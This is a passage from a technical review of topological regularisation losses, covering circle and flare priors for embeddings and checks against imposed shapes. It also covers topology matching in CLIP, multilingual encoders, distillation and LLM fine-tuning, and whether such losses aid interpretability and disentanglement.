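The obvious loss would count the holes and square the difference from the desired number. *Hodge Spectral Surrogates for Topology-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains why gradient descent cannot use it: the count changes only in jumps, so it gives no direction in which to move. The lengths of the bars change continuously. Vandaele and colleagues therefore sort the bars of one dimension from longest to shortest and use

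L_topo = μ Σ (d_l − b_l), summed over bars l = i to j

Training lengthens the chosen bars when μ = −1 and shortens them when μ = 1. In H0, the infinite bar counts as the first bar and is excluded from the sum.

Minimizing −d_k in H0 encourages at least k clusters, because the bars earlier in the list are at least as long. For six points at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, −d₂ is −6 and −d₃ is only −1. To get three clusters, a designer would use −d₃, and training would have to split one of the two groups to lower the loss much.

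For a circle, the loss is −(d₁ − b₁) in H1. Both terms are necessary. When Heiter and colleagues rewarded only a late death, the loop grew but kept its gaps or gained new ones. When they rewarded only an early birth, the gaps closed but the loop did not grow. Rewarding the second-longest bar instead produced two loops of equal size.

Branches need an extra step, since a Y and a straight line both have one component and no loops. Vandaele and colleagues call a star-like shape a flare, and detect it by removing the points near the centre. They keep a point at distance r from the mean if 1 − r/r_max ≤ τ, where r_max is the largest such distance. For example, in a Y with one point at the centre and four along each arm, with neighbouring points 1 apart, every finite H0 bar has length 1. The same is true of a line with two such arms. Setting τ = 0.75 removes only the central point from each shape.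 This leaves the Y in three pieces that are √3 apart, so d₃ = √3, while the line is left in two pieces and its d₃ is still 1. The full loss for a flare is the total length of the finite H0 bars of the whole cloud, minus d₃ of the outer points. Minimising the first term keeps the cloud connected.

### Sampling against lone points

On its own, the loss for two clusters moves a single point far away from all the others. This is correct by the definition of H0 but useless to someone looking for two communities. Vandaele and colleagues therefore average the loss over one to ten random subsets at each step, each containing a fraction f of the points.

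Carrière and colleagues use subsampling mainly to spread the gradient over more points, but here it also changes what the loss rewards. In a network of 34 people with f = 0.25, a lone outlier appears in only about a quarter of the subsets, so moving it away brings little reward, whereas at least one member of a 17-person cluster appears in more than 99% of them. The fraction f still has to be chosen carefully. On a noisy circle with f = 0.25, Heiter and colleagues found that the largest loop changed depending on whether two points near the centre were in the subset. With f = 1 the loop was clean, but only some of the points lay on it, and it did not match the true circle well.

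### Experiments on data with a known shape

Each experiment adds λL_topo to the embedding method's ordinary objective. For PCA, that objective is the reconstruction error of a projection XW, where the two columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. The noisy circle in the table consists of 50 points on a circle of radius 1, with random noise between −0.45 and 0.45 in each of 500 dimensions. DeepWalk embeds the nodes of a graph.

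To test whether the prior made the two-dimensional embeddings more informative, both papers trained a simple predictor on them. For the noisy circle, it predicted the noise-free coordinates and was scored by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction. For the other data, it predicted the known group and was scored by accuracy. Each entry gives the score for the ordinary embedding, then the score for the embedding with the prior, both averaged over 100 random splits.

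| Data | Size | Prior | Method | 2022 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy circle | 50 points, 500 dimensions | Circle | PCA | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| Cell cycle | 264 cells, 6,812 dimensions | Circle | PCA | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| Branching cells | 154 cells, 1,770 dimensions | Flare | UMAP | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| Karate club | 34 people | Two clusters | DeepWalk | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

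The large gain on the noisy circle shrank to 0.05 in the 2023 paper, which forces the columns of W to be exactly perpendicular. That gain is small beside the standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.20 across splits. In 2022 a penalty kept the columns only roughly perpendicular, and Heiter and colleagues found that this penalty, not the topological loss, had pushed W towards the two dimensions that contain the circle. They suspect a numerical artefact combined with too high a learning rate. On the branching cells the gain is 4 points, with a standard deviation of 8. Training on the topological loss alone scored higher still, at 0.85, although Heiter and colleagues describe the resulting picture as more fragmented.

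The shapes changed far more than the scores. On the cell-cycle data, the lifetime of the longest loop rose from 10 to 64, while the reconstruction error rose by 1%, from 6.70 to 6.78. Heiter and colleagues infer that the reconstruction error is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small shift of the projection can make the loop much clearer. This helps when the prior is right, but it also means that a wrong prior can impose its shape with little increase in reconstruction error.

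The cell-cycle labels are a weak test of the circle. They divide the cells into three stages, and three groups can be arranged around a circle in only one order, ignoring direction. Accuracy can therefore measure whether the stages stay separate, but not whether the cells within each stage are in the right order. Both papers also derive a continuous phase for each cell by projecting the cells onto the most persistent loop. Without the prior, most cells land on a single edge of a spurious loop, and with it they spread more smoothly around the cycle. But the projection relies on the same feature that the loss enlarges, and the papers judge the result by eye.

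### Circles in data that have none

In 2022, Vandaele and colleagues tested wrong priors on the noisy circle, using PCA with a topological loss for either two loops or a flare. Both embeddings stayed close to the single true circle. They suggested that a linear projection might have difficulty showing a shape that is not in the data. Heiter and colleagues repeated the two-loop test with the corrected optimiser and got two loops, with a reconstruction error very similar to that of the single circle. The penalty that had pulled W towards the right dimensions probably also kept the earlier embeddings close to the circle.

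They then removed the circle from the data and kept only the noise. For 50 random points in 500 dimensions, the loss produced a circle much like the one it had produced for the real data. In 10 dimensions the circle was far less pronounced, even though they raised λ to 10 from the 0.0005 used on the noisy circle.

Linear algebra explains the difference. When there are more dimensions than points, XW = E generally has a solution W for every arrangement E of the points in the plane. Requiring the columns of W to be perpendicular and of length 1 limits only the size of the arrangement. The projection can place 50 points of this noise in 500 dimensions exactly on a circle with a radius of up to about 1.1, slightly larger than the real circle in the synthetic data. In 10 dimensions, W has only 20 entries, too few to position 50 points freely. The two sets of cells also have many more dimensions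 than points, so a circle or a flare in their embeddings is not by itself evidence that the data have that shape.

Training can produce a false circle even when the data contain a real one. Heiter and colleagues placed 100 points on a circle in 10 dimensions and rescaled every dimension to the same variance, so that PCA could not single out the two that contained the circle. Training opened a spurious hole when it started from the PCA projection, but reached a much lower total loss when it started from those two dimensions. Running the optimisation from several starting points and comparing the total losses would catch some of these errors.

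UMAP is more flexible than a projection because it optimises the coordinates of each point directly. Heiter and colleagues tried to impose a circle on a UMAP embedding of the branching cells. At λ = 10 the UMAP loss prevented a hole from forming, at λ = 50 a circle appeared, and at λ = 100 the circle grew, with the ends of the branches mostly outside it. In the 2022 version of this test, which used no sampling, most cells stayed clumped together at λ = 100 and did not join the circle. The UMAP loss also began to rise again during training. Vandaele and colleagues thought these signs might show a user that the prior was too strong.

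Heiter and colleagues reject the idea that a true shape appears at a small λ and a false one only at a large λ, because the λ at which a shape appears depends mainly on the relative sizes of the two losses. In their experiments with correct priors, λ ranged from 0.0005 for the noisy circle to 50 for the karate club. A λ of 50 also produced the false circle in the branching cells. They conclude that topological regularisation "cannot and should not be used" to test whether data have a given shape.

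### Checks that can expose an imposed shape

A sweep over λ is more informative when compared with the same sweep on data without the shape. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* uses a suitable kind of control on scGPT, a model of gene activity. It shuffles the features of the gene embeddings to break the relations between features, then measures the loops again. In lung data, 11 of the model's 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than the shuffled versions. That study only measures loops produced by ordinary training. When a loss has rewarded the loop, the control must also repeat the training on the shuffled data, because shuffling a finished embedding would destroy even an imposed loop and make it look significant. The random data of Heiter and colleagues are the right kind of control, and their circle fails this control in 500 dimensions.

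Held-out points give a stricter test. Heiter and colleagues embedded all the points before splitting them, so their prediction scores don't measure how well the projection works on new data. If a user fits W to 50 noise points and then projects new ones, the new points form a blob around the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.26 along each axis, even when the first 50 form a perfect circle. New points from a real circle would still fall around a ring if W had found the right dimensions. The same test works for a trained encoder, but not for coordinates that UMAP has optimised individually, because they provide no map for new points.

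Comparing the embedding with the input shows whether the loss has restored a loop or exaggerated it. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) makes this comparison on 72 frames of each of 100 rotating objects, after dividing all distances by their median. The longest-lived loop had a median lifetime of 0.387 in pixel space and at most 0.196 in the trained encoders, so the encoders had lost part of a real loop. Seventy-two evenly spaced points on a perfect circle would have a lifetime of about 1.16. A loss that simply maximises the lifetime therefore pushes the embedding towards a loop three times as prominent as the one in the images.

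A loop that passes these checks may still represent something other than what the designer intended. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) points out that a loop in brain recordings could reflect an animal's head direction, its direction of movement or something unrelated. Its algorithm, CIRCOL, matches each persistent loop to one or a combination of the circular variables that the scientist lists as candidates. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) uses both this kind of matching and a random control on a network that learned modular arithmetic. When the network began to generalise, a loop appeared that was far more persistent than those in random point clouds, and positions around it came to match the true remainders almost perfectly. No loss term encouraged the loop, so it is much stronger evidence than a circle produced by a prior.

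The effect of a topological loss could come from its topological part or simply from the extra force it puts on the points. *Topology-Aware Differentiable Triangle-Soup Reconstruction via Persistent Homology* (Chongpermwattanapol, Damnernyut and Kanongchaiyos, 2026) compares a persistence loss with a non-topological repulsion of matched strength. In the paper's reconstructions of three-dimensional shapes, the repulsion erased two voids and collapsed a loop, whereas the persistence loss gave the right number of features every time. This control would be equally useful for latent codes.

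### Building the circle or torus into the network

Several networks obtain a circular or toroidal latent space without a persistence loss. *Latent periodic process inference from single-cell RNA-seq data* introduces Cyclum, an autoencoder for the cell cycle that gives each cell a single number and passes it through sines and cosines in the decoder. The number then acts as an angle and gives the cell's phase directly. Cyclum therefore doesn't need a loss on loops, which has no gradient until a loop exists.

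van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*, do this for variational autoencoders. They give each latent coordinate a periodic, bounded or unbounded distribution and combine the coordinates, so that two periodic ones form a torus. The usual Gaussian prior pulls codes towards a shape without a hole, which works against data that go round in a circle. In tests on rotated and cyclically shifted digits, a prior with the matching topology removed this conflict.

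In such models, persistent homology is used to check the shape after training. *CHyLL* (2025) learns latent spaces for systems whose smooth motion is interrupted by jumps, such as a bouncing ball. For a system whose true shape is a torus, the codes had one lasting component, two long-lived loops and one void, as a torus does. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) builds a torus into a middle layer of a network that models grid cells, the neurons that track an animal's position. Its diagrams confirm a torus in the output, but because the torus was built in, they show only that the later layers preserved it.

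A model with the shape built in can still impose false structure. Cyclum would assign a phase even to cells that do not divide, so a user would need to compare its error on held-out cells with that of a decoder without the periodic functions.

A persistence loss for a torus would lengthen two bars in H1 and one in H2, but it cannot favour the torus over a sphere with two separate loops attached, which has the same bars. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) distinguishes the two shapes by the cup product, an algebraic operation that combines two loops. The product of the two loops is the void on a torus and zero on the other shape. This stricter test confirmed a torus in recordings from 17 of 27 groups of grid cells. A designer who uses a loss based only on the bars therefore has to check the cup product separately.

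## Matching topology between models and between images and text

A topological loss that copies the shape of raw data inherits the faults of raw distances, such as comparing photographs pixel by pixel. The representations of a large pretrained model are a more promising target because the distances between them already partly reflect meaning. Researchers have used topological terms to match text to images, other languages to English, and small networks to large ones. In image–text models, these terms usually improve accuracy by at most one or two percentage points, and plain distance matching did about as well in the one study that tested both.

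### CLIP and the task residual

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which map their inputs to the same space. During training on 400 million images with captions, it learned to place each image near its own caption and away from the others. It can therefore classify images without further training. A user embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, and CLIP compares the image x with each class embedding wᵢ:

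p(class i) = exp(x·wᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(x·wⱼ/τ)

All vectors have length 1, and τ is about 0.01. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", the probability CLIP assigns to "cat" is e⁵ ≈ 148 times the probability it assigns to "dog".

Huang (2025), in *Topology-Aware CLIP Few-shot Learning*, adapts CLIP to new tasks with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Both encoders stay frozen. Huang builds on an existing method, TaskRes, which trains one vector per class and adds it to that class's text embedding. To the usual cross-entropy loss L_CE, Huang adds the representation topology divergence (RTD) between the image embeddings and the adjusted text embeddings:

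L = L_CE + λ · RTD

Because RTD compares paired points, every batch contains exactly one image from each class. The batch size is therefore 10 on the satellite images of EuroSAT and 101 on Food101. The image embeddings are fixed, so the term can only move the text embeddings. For example, if cats and dogs form two separate groups among the image embeddings, the term penalises text embeddings in which those groups merge too early.

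RTD compares distances among images with distances among texts, but never compares an image with a text. Rotating all the text embeddings together would leave RTD unchanged but ruin the classifier, so cross-entropy has to keep each text near its images. The two losses can also conflict. If two breeds of dog look alike, RTD may pull their text embeddings together while cross-entropy pushes them apart.

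Across six data sets and different numbers of examples, the method nearly always beat TaskRes, which is the same method without the topological term. Huang reports an average gain over the baselines of 1–2% and shows the individual accuracies only in a plot. Tip-Adapter-F, which compares new images with stored training images, often did better on aircraft, food and pets. The topological method was best on textures and on Caltech101's general objects with 16 examples per class.

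The term may not account for all of the improvement. Huang tuned λ separately for each data set and number of examples, and does not mention using a validation set. Drawing one image per class could also help by itself, as class-based batches did in the experiments of Hofer and colleagues.

### Gains by number of examples

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Homology Consistency Constrained Efficient Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, give exact figures for an earlier method that uses only H0. The method builds the minimum spanning tree of the image embeddings in a batch of 256. For each tree edge, it compares the direction from one image embedding to the other with the direction between the text embeddings of their classes. The loss is 1 minus the average cosine of the angle between the two directions. Unlike RTD, this loss changes when the text embeddings are rotated. Edges between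 two images of the same class have no text direction to match, since both images have the same text.

A second term moves each text so that the images of its class all lie in a similar direction from it. It applies to the endpoints of tree edges, which include every point, so it does not depend on topology. It does not apply when there is only one example per class. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

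| Examples per class | TaskRes | With tree term | With both terms | Tip-Adapter-F | With tree term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.44 | 61.46 | – | 61.16 | 61.17 | – |
| 2 | 62.28 | 62.38 | 62.34 | 61.74 | 61.76 | 61.79 |
| 4 | 62.78 | 62.95 | 62.86 | 62.65 | 62.70 | 62.73 |
| 8 | 64.30 | 64.40 | 64.47 | 64.07 | 64.22 | 64.37 |
| 16 | 65.41 | 65.74 | 65.90 | 65.43 | 65.99 | 66.04 |

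The tree term adds almost nothing with one example and 0.3 to 0.6 points with 16. Zhang and colleagues explain that more images give a better estimate of the space's shape. However, they chose the weights of the terms at 16 examples and reused them for smaller numbers, which favours the 16-example results. Averaged over 11 data sets with 16 examples, the full method gained 0.40 points over TaskRes and 1.04 over Tip-Adapter-F. With three stronger image encoders, the gain over TaskRes on ImageNet was 0.26 to 0.36 points.

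This study lacks an obvious control, which would match directions between random pairs of images, or all pairs, instead of those the tree selects. Neither this study nor Huang's compares its term with plain distance matching. Huang suggests that loops could capture gradual variation among related classes, such as breeds of dog, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that features above H0 brought almost no benefit. Huang reported larger gains but did not test an H0-only version, so those gains cannot be attributed to loops.

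### A direct comparison with distance matching

You, Kang and Jung (2025), in *Topological Alignment of Shared Vision-Language Embedding Space*, did test a distance-matching term. CLIP's text encoder works well mainly in English. An earlier model, MCLIP, trains a multilingual encoder to give a translated caption the same embedding that CLIP gives the English original. Its loss L_pw is the mean squared difference between the two embeddings. You and colleagues add two terms:

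L = L_pw + β · L_ta + γ · L_dm

L_ta is a distance between the H0 diagrams of 256 English embeddings and their 256 translated counterparts. L_dm is the mean squared difference between the pairwise distance matrices of the two sets. Both terms have a weight of 0.01. Raising either weight to 0.1 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes.

If the multilingual encoder reproduced the English embeddings exactly, all three terms would be zero, so the added terms can only affect how its remaining errors are arranged. A diagram does not record which points are which, but this matters less here than in an autoencoder because L_pw matches each caption to its own target.

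To evaluate the encoder, You and colleagues paired it with CLIP's image encoder and classified images using class names in 13 languages. They trained on either 2 million captions or 1% of the data. For the larger image encoder, ViT-B/16+, 7 million captions were available. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Images and encoder | Training data | MCLIP | With distance matching | With topological term | With both |
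|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | 1% | 30.21 | 31.12 | 30.45 | 31.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/32 | Full | 50.72 | 50.53 | 50.73 | 51.32 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16+ | 1% | 50.24 | 52.33 | 51.42 | 53.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16+ | Full | 64.54 | 65.92 | 66.18 | 65.53 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 1% | 11.98 | 12.34 | 12.51 | 12.18 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | Full | 34.01 | 34.40 | 34.07 | 34.37 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16+ | 1% | 19.65 | 20.70 | 20.18 | 21.44 |
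| ImageNet, ViT-B/16+ | Full | 39.63 | 40.55 | 39.83 | 40.43 |

You et al. conclude that distance matching adds nothing by itself while the topological term does. They base this on tests on CIFAR-100 with the smaller image encoder, which measured how often the right class was the top guess, among the top five or among the top ten. The topological term beat MCLIP on all three measures with both amounts of training data, while distance matching did so in only one of the six comparisons. But across all eight settings in the table, distance matching has higher top-guess accuracy than the topological term in five, and its average gain over MCLIP is 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 for the topological term and 1.2 for both together. In matching images to captions and captions to images, each term won four of eight comparisons.

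Most of these differences are small relative to the variation between training runs, as another of their tests shows. L_ta projects the points of both diagrams onto random directions and compares the sorted results. Every H0 feature is born at 0, so each projection multiplies all the death times by a constant, and every direction gives the same comparison up to a factor. Using more directions should therefore hardly matter. Yet top-ten accuracy with 1% of the data was 67.0% with 5 directions, 66.8% with 10, 68.2% with 30, 69.9% with 50 and 69.0% with 100. Most of this 3-point spread is probably chance, and it is wider than the 1.4-point gain over MCLIP on the same measure. That gain is an average over three runs, but the full-data results come from single runs.

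Adding H1 lowered top-ten accuracy from 69.9% to 69.0%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The combined loss did reduce the distance between the English and Korean H0 diagrams by 19% compared with MCLIP, but it reduced the distance between the embeddings themselves by only 4%.

### Distillation from a large network to a small one

MCLIP's training is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Usually the student is smaller and the aim is to keep as much of the teacher's accuracy as possible. Kim, You and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Topological Characteristics Help in Knowledge Distillation?* that matching individual features or pairs of features is an inefficient way to transfer the structure of a complex latent space. Their method, TopKD, turns each persistence diagram into a persistence image, a grid on which every bar adds a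 blurred spot, and penalises the squared difference between the teacher's image and the student's.

To save time, a frozen network called RipsNet estimates the persistence images directly from the features. The gradient passes through RipsNet instead of a few critical distances, so it can reach many more points. However, the student may learn to fit RipsNet's errors instead of matching the true diagram.

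The argument against pairwise methods can apply only when the student is too small to match every pairwise distance. These distances determine the whole diagram, so a student that matched them all would match the topology as well. When the student can't, a topological term can help by giving priority to the distances that matter for connectivity. Whether these are the right distances to prioritise is an empirical question.

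*Persistent Cross Entropy* (2026) argues that TopKD's loss treats teacher and student alike, although only the student should change to match the teacher. Its replacement loss computes exact H0 diagrams, uses the student's diagram to assign probabilities to the teacher's bars, and penalises low probabilities. In a test on CIFAR-100, the student's diagram accounted for more of the teacher's by the end of training. The loss optimises something close to this, so this result alone is not evidence of a better student. The teacher (ResNet56) and student (ResNet20) each had under a million parameters, so the test provides little evidence about large pretrained models.

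### Language models

Pan, Xu and Peng (2026), in *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, use H0 in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fine-tune the models on example conversations using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. For each micro-batch of up to 32 conversations, the program does the following:

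1. It represents each prompt by the average of its last-layer activations, and each reference answer by the average of its input embeddings.
2. It builds the spanning tree of all these points and keeps the edges that join a prompt to an answer, called bridges.
3. For each bridge, it compares the bridge's direction with the direction from the prompt's point to the average last-layer activation over the model's answer. The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle, averaged over the bridges.

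Topology only determines which answer serves as a prompt's target, and that answer may belong to a different prompt. No gradient passes through the construction of the tree, so the loss doesn't reward any particular number of clusters or loops.

Pan and colleagues compared this selection with simpler ones on Qwen. The reward score comes from a separate model trained on human preferences, and the win rate is against the model without the added term.

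| Target for each prompt | Reward score | Win rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | 64.2 | – | 68.5% |
| Random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% | 68.9% |
| Its own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% |
| Nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% | 70.5% |
| Answer at the other end of a bridge | 67.8 | 58.4% | 71.8% |

Choosing the nearest answer accounts for 2.6 of the 3.6 points gained on the reward score, so the spanning tree accounts for at most the remaining 1.0. Each result comes from one training run. Pan and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but they resampled only the test prompts, which does not measure variation between training runs. On Llama, the bridge term raised the reward score from 61.2 to 64.1.

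The tree may also not reflect the data well. Prompts and answers come from opposite ends of the network, and nothing ensures that their clouds overlap. If the clouds lie far apart, the tree has a single bridge, and the loss acts on only one prompt per micro-batch. Pan and colleagues describe counting the bridges but give no counts. They also compute distances in a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits, so many distances probably tie, and the sorting order then decides which of the tied edges enter the tree.

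In a second training stage, the model learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. The main added loss term aligns the difference between the two answers' activations with a vector for the topic and does not use persistent homology. It raised the score on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, from 84.5 to 87.2. A version that selects pairs with a spanning tree reached 87.4, so almost all of the gain is possible without topology.

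Other work on language models uses topology less directly. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) trains soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the input text, with a loss motivated by persistent homology. The loss controls distances to nearest neighbours and makes the vectors attract and repel one another. It shapes these parameters rather than the model's representations of inputs. *TopoTuner* (2026) uses H0 in fine-tuning three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but its training loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

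Little work has examined which layer to use. The CLIP studies apply their terms to the encoders' final embeddings. Pan and colleagues compared four layers for the second training stage and got RewardBench scores of 86.8 for the last layer, 87.0 for the second from the end, 87.2 for the fourth from the end and 86.5 for the eighth from the end. They used the version of their method without persistent homology, so the comparison does not show which layer suits a topological term.

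## Whether the representations become easier to interpret

A more accurate model is not always easier to interpret, and researchers mean at least three things by interpretability. Some want a two- or three-dimensional map that does not mislead readers about the data. Others want directions or regions of the latent space that a person can label, such as "size" or "place names". Those who study a model's inner workings want to know what later layers do with the representation. Good results on one do not carry over to the others. There is some evidence that topological losses help with maps and labelable features, but nobody seems to have tested whether later layers use the shapes these losses create.

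### Faithful pictures

Many relations in data form clusters, cycles or nested groups, and a reader can see these structures directly in a map that preserves them. For example, if an encoder cuts the weekly cycle between Sunday and Monday, the two days end up at opposite ends of the map, and a reader will take them for the least similar pair.

Ordinary training can destroy such shapes even when the classes could be separated without doing so. *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness* (2022) gives an example in which two classes of points form linked rings in three dimensions. Separating the rings in three dimensions requires cutting one, but in four dimensions both can stay whole. A classifier trained only with cross-entropy lost the rings in its last layer. With an added loss term that preserves distances, the classifier separated the rings and kept both intact. The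 added term is geometric rather than topological, and the rings are visible only through a UMAP projection.

The SPHERES pictures also support topological autoencoders, but the people who judged them already knew the right answer. Only a user study can show whether readers who don't know it would find it. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of embedding methods, describes user studies as relatively rare and recommends larger ones in which participants have specific goals. *DumbleDR* (2021) collected the preferences of 54 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, in online sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. But people may well prefer a picture with crisp clusters that are not in the data.

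No published study appears to have compared how accurately people read topologically trained and ordinary representations. To test this, researchers could show participants both kinds for data with a known arrangement, ask which groups are adjacent or nested, and count the errors. They should also test an ordinary map accompanied by a topological check. According to the 2025 review, persistent homology can confirm whether a loop in a picture exists in the original data. This works for any embedding, so readers may not need a specially trained one.

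### Why distances cannot name neurons

A loss that depends only on Euclidean distances cannot make individual neurons meaningful, because it stays the same when the whole representation rotates. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I. Then

‖Qzᵢ − Qzⱼ‖² = (zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀQᵀQ(zᵢ − zⱼ) = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

Rotating a representation leaves every distance unchanged, along with every persistence diagram and loss computed from those distances. For example, if one coordinate of a two-dimensional code records size and the other records colour, a 45° rotation makes each coordinate an equal mixture of the two, but the loss stays the same. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn against treating rotated representations as equivalent when the axes have meanings, as in word embeddings with an axis from "bright" to "dark".

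The ordinary loss may not determine the rotation of the codes either. If the next layer multiplies the code z by a weight matrix W, rotating the code to Qz and replacing W with WQᵀ gives exactly the same outputs, since WQᵀQz = Wz. This change also leaves an L2 penalty on the weights unchanged.

Some networks favour particular axes. A ReLU sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time, so its output changes if the codes are rotated first. The connectivity loss of Hofer and colleagues measures distance as the sum of absolute coordinate differences, so the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the origin before a 45° rotation and about 1.41 after it. Their loss therefore depends on the axes, but it does not connect any axis to a concept.

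The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of nameable features. Clusters and loops survive a rotation, and a person can label them. Directions survive too, and anyone with labelled examples can find them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the representation. The accuracy gains that Mordacq and colleagues report are for such classifiers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes, however, that probes test what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

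Topology alone determines even less about a representation than distances do, because it permits any continuous, reversible distortion. Such a distortion could squeeze 23 hours of a daily cycle into a tenth of a ring and stretch the remaining hour over the rest. The result would still be a ring, but a reader would badly misjudge how far apart two times are. Persistence diagrams rule out some of these distortions because they also record scale. With one point per hour, for example, the stretched hour would leave a gap so wide that the diagram would show no loop.

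### A loss that shifts one coordinate at a time

A representation is disentangled if each coordinate corresponds to one factor of variation, such as an object's size. Balabin, Voronkova and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement Learning via Topology*, train variational autoencoders for this with a loss called TopDis:

1. The encoder turns a batch of images into codes, and the program picks one latent coordinate at random.
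2. The program shifts that coordinate in every code to z′ = F⁻¹(F(z) ± C), where F is the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian fitted to the coordinate. It drops any code for which F(z) ± C falls outside the range from 0 to 1.
3. The decoder turns the original and the shifted codes into two sets of images.
4. The added loss is the representation topology divergence (RTD) between the two sets.

With C = 1/8, an upward shift moves a code at the mean by 0.32 standard deviations and a code at the 80th percentile by 0.60. These unequal steps keep the distribution Gaussian. When the gradients of the topological and reconstruction losses conflict, the program removes the conflicting part.

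Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions about the model or the data. For a Gaussian prior, this is because rotating the codes leaves their distribution unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation. Balabin and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to TopDis, because it intervenes on single coordinates instead of relying on statistical independence. Rotating the codes does change which images TopDis compares.

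A low RTD does not guarantee that each coordinate captures a single property. Balabin and colleagues illustrate RTD with images of simple shapes. Moving every shape equally far to the right gives an RTD of zero, while transforming each one at random gives a large value. But moving every shape equally far along a diagonal would also preserve all the distances between images, so a coordinate that mixes horizontal and vertical position could do as well as one that separates them.

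Balabin and colleagues added TopDis to five existing methods and tested them on four data sets with known factors. The table gives each DCI disentanglement score without TopDis, then with it. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes this score as a measure of the extent to which each coordinate is useful for predicting a single factor. Higher scores are better.

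| Method | dSprites (simple shapes) | 3D Shapes | 3D Faces | MPI 3D (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.440 → 0.506 | 0.913 → 0.998 | 0.873 → 0.854 | 0.238 → 0.337 |
| FactorVAE | 0.534 → 0.521 | 0.848 → 0.940 | 0.848 → 0.867 | 0.391 → 0.438 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.543 → 0.556 | 0.877 → 0.901 | 0.822 → 0.859 | 0.233 → 0.356 |
| ControlVAE | 0.557 → 0.578 | 0.633 → 0.795 | 0.713 → 0.760 | 0.178 → 0.274 |
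| DAVA | 0.395 → 0.551 | 0.762 → 0.836 | 0.822 → 0.814 | 0.268 → 0.401 |

The score rises in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average gain over all 20 is 0.06. The gains are largest on the robot arm, at 0.10 on average, and smallest on faces, at 0.02. Some gains are within the variation between runs, such as the 0.07 gain for β-VAE on dSprites, where the standard deviation without TopDis is 0.10. Across all four measures that *Disentanglement Learning via Topology* reports, TopDis raises 70 of 80 scores, lowers five and leaves five unchanged. These results are the broadest evidence that a topological loss makes single coordinates more meaningful.

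A higher disentanglement score doesn't ensure that a person can tell what a coordinate represents. In *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019) compared six methods on robot-arm images and found no consistent correlation between five such scores and what they saw when they inspected the codes. Balabin and colleagues inspected their codes by varying one coordinate and looking at the decoded images. On 3D Shapes, FactorVAE mixed shape with scale, and adding TopDis separated them. This check would have been more convincing if the viewers had not known which model produced which images.

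The improvement may not require topology either. *Disentangled Representation Learning Through Geometry Preservation with the Gromov-Monge Gap* (Uscidda et al., 2024) reports that a loss that preserves geometry also helps disentanglement on four standard benchmarks.

### Features that cover one region

A feature can be hard to name because it responds to unrelated inputs. Sparsity penalties limit how many inputs activate a feature, but the few that remain may have nothing in common. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, instead require that the inputs lie close together. For feature j, their loss, COH, includes the variance

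Varⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − ψⱼ‖²

where rᵢ is the code of input i, vᵢⱼ is the share of the feature's total squared activation that falls on that input, and ψⱼ is the average of the codes with these weights. If a feature responds equally to two inputs whose codes are 1 apart, its variance is 0.25. If the codes are 10 apart, the variance is 25, although the feature is equally sparse in both cases.

COH applies the same formula to the features that each input activates. Further terms ensure that every input lies near the centre of some feature's region and that every feature describes some input well. COH itself uses no persistent homology, but Gaukstad and colleagues prove that when all these quantities are at most ε and the averaging does not stretch distances, the persistence diagrams of the inputs and of the features differ by at most a multiple of √ε. For example, if the data lie on a circle, the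 features must divide it into arcs.

The rotation argument does not apply to COH, because a rotation mixes the features and could make activations negative, which the method does not allow. In the word embeddings of the language model BERT, COH produced features for kinship terms, years, place names and hedging adverbs, among others. Requiring non-negative activations without COH produced essentially no such features.

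This is the most direct evidence that training for shape can give features a person can name, but non-negativity alone is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would be sparse autoencoders, which researchers commonly use to extract nameable features from language models. Gaukstad and colleagues expect little benefit in ordinary classifiers, because cross-entropy removes most of the variation within each class and leaves COH little to organise.

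### Moving a representation around a loop

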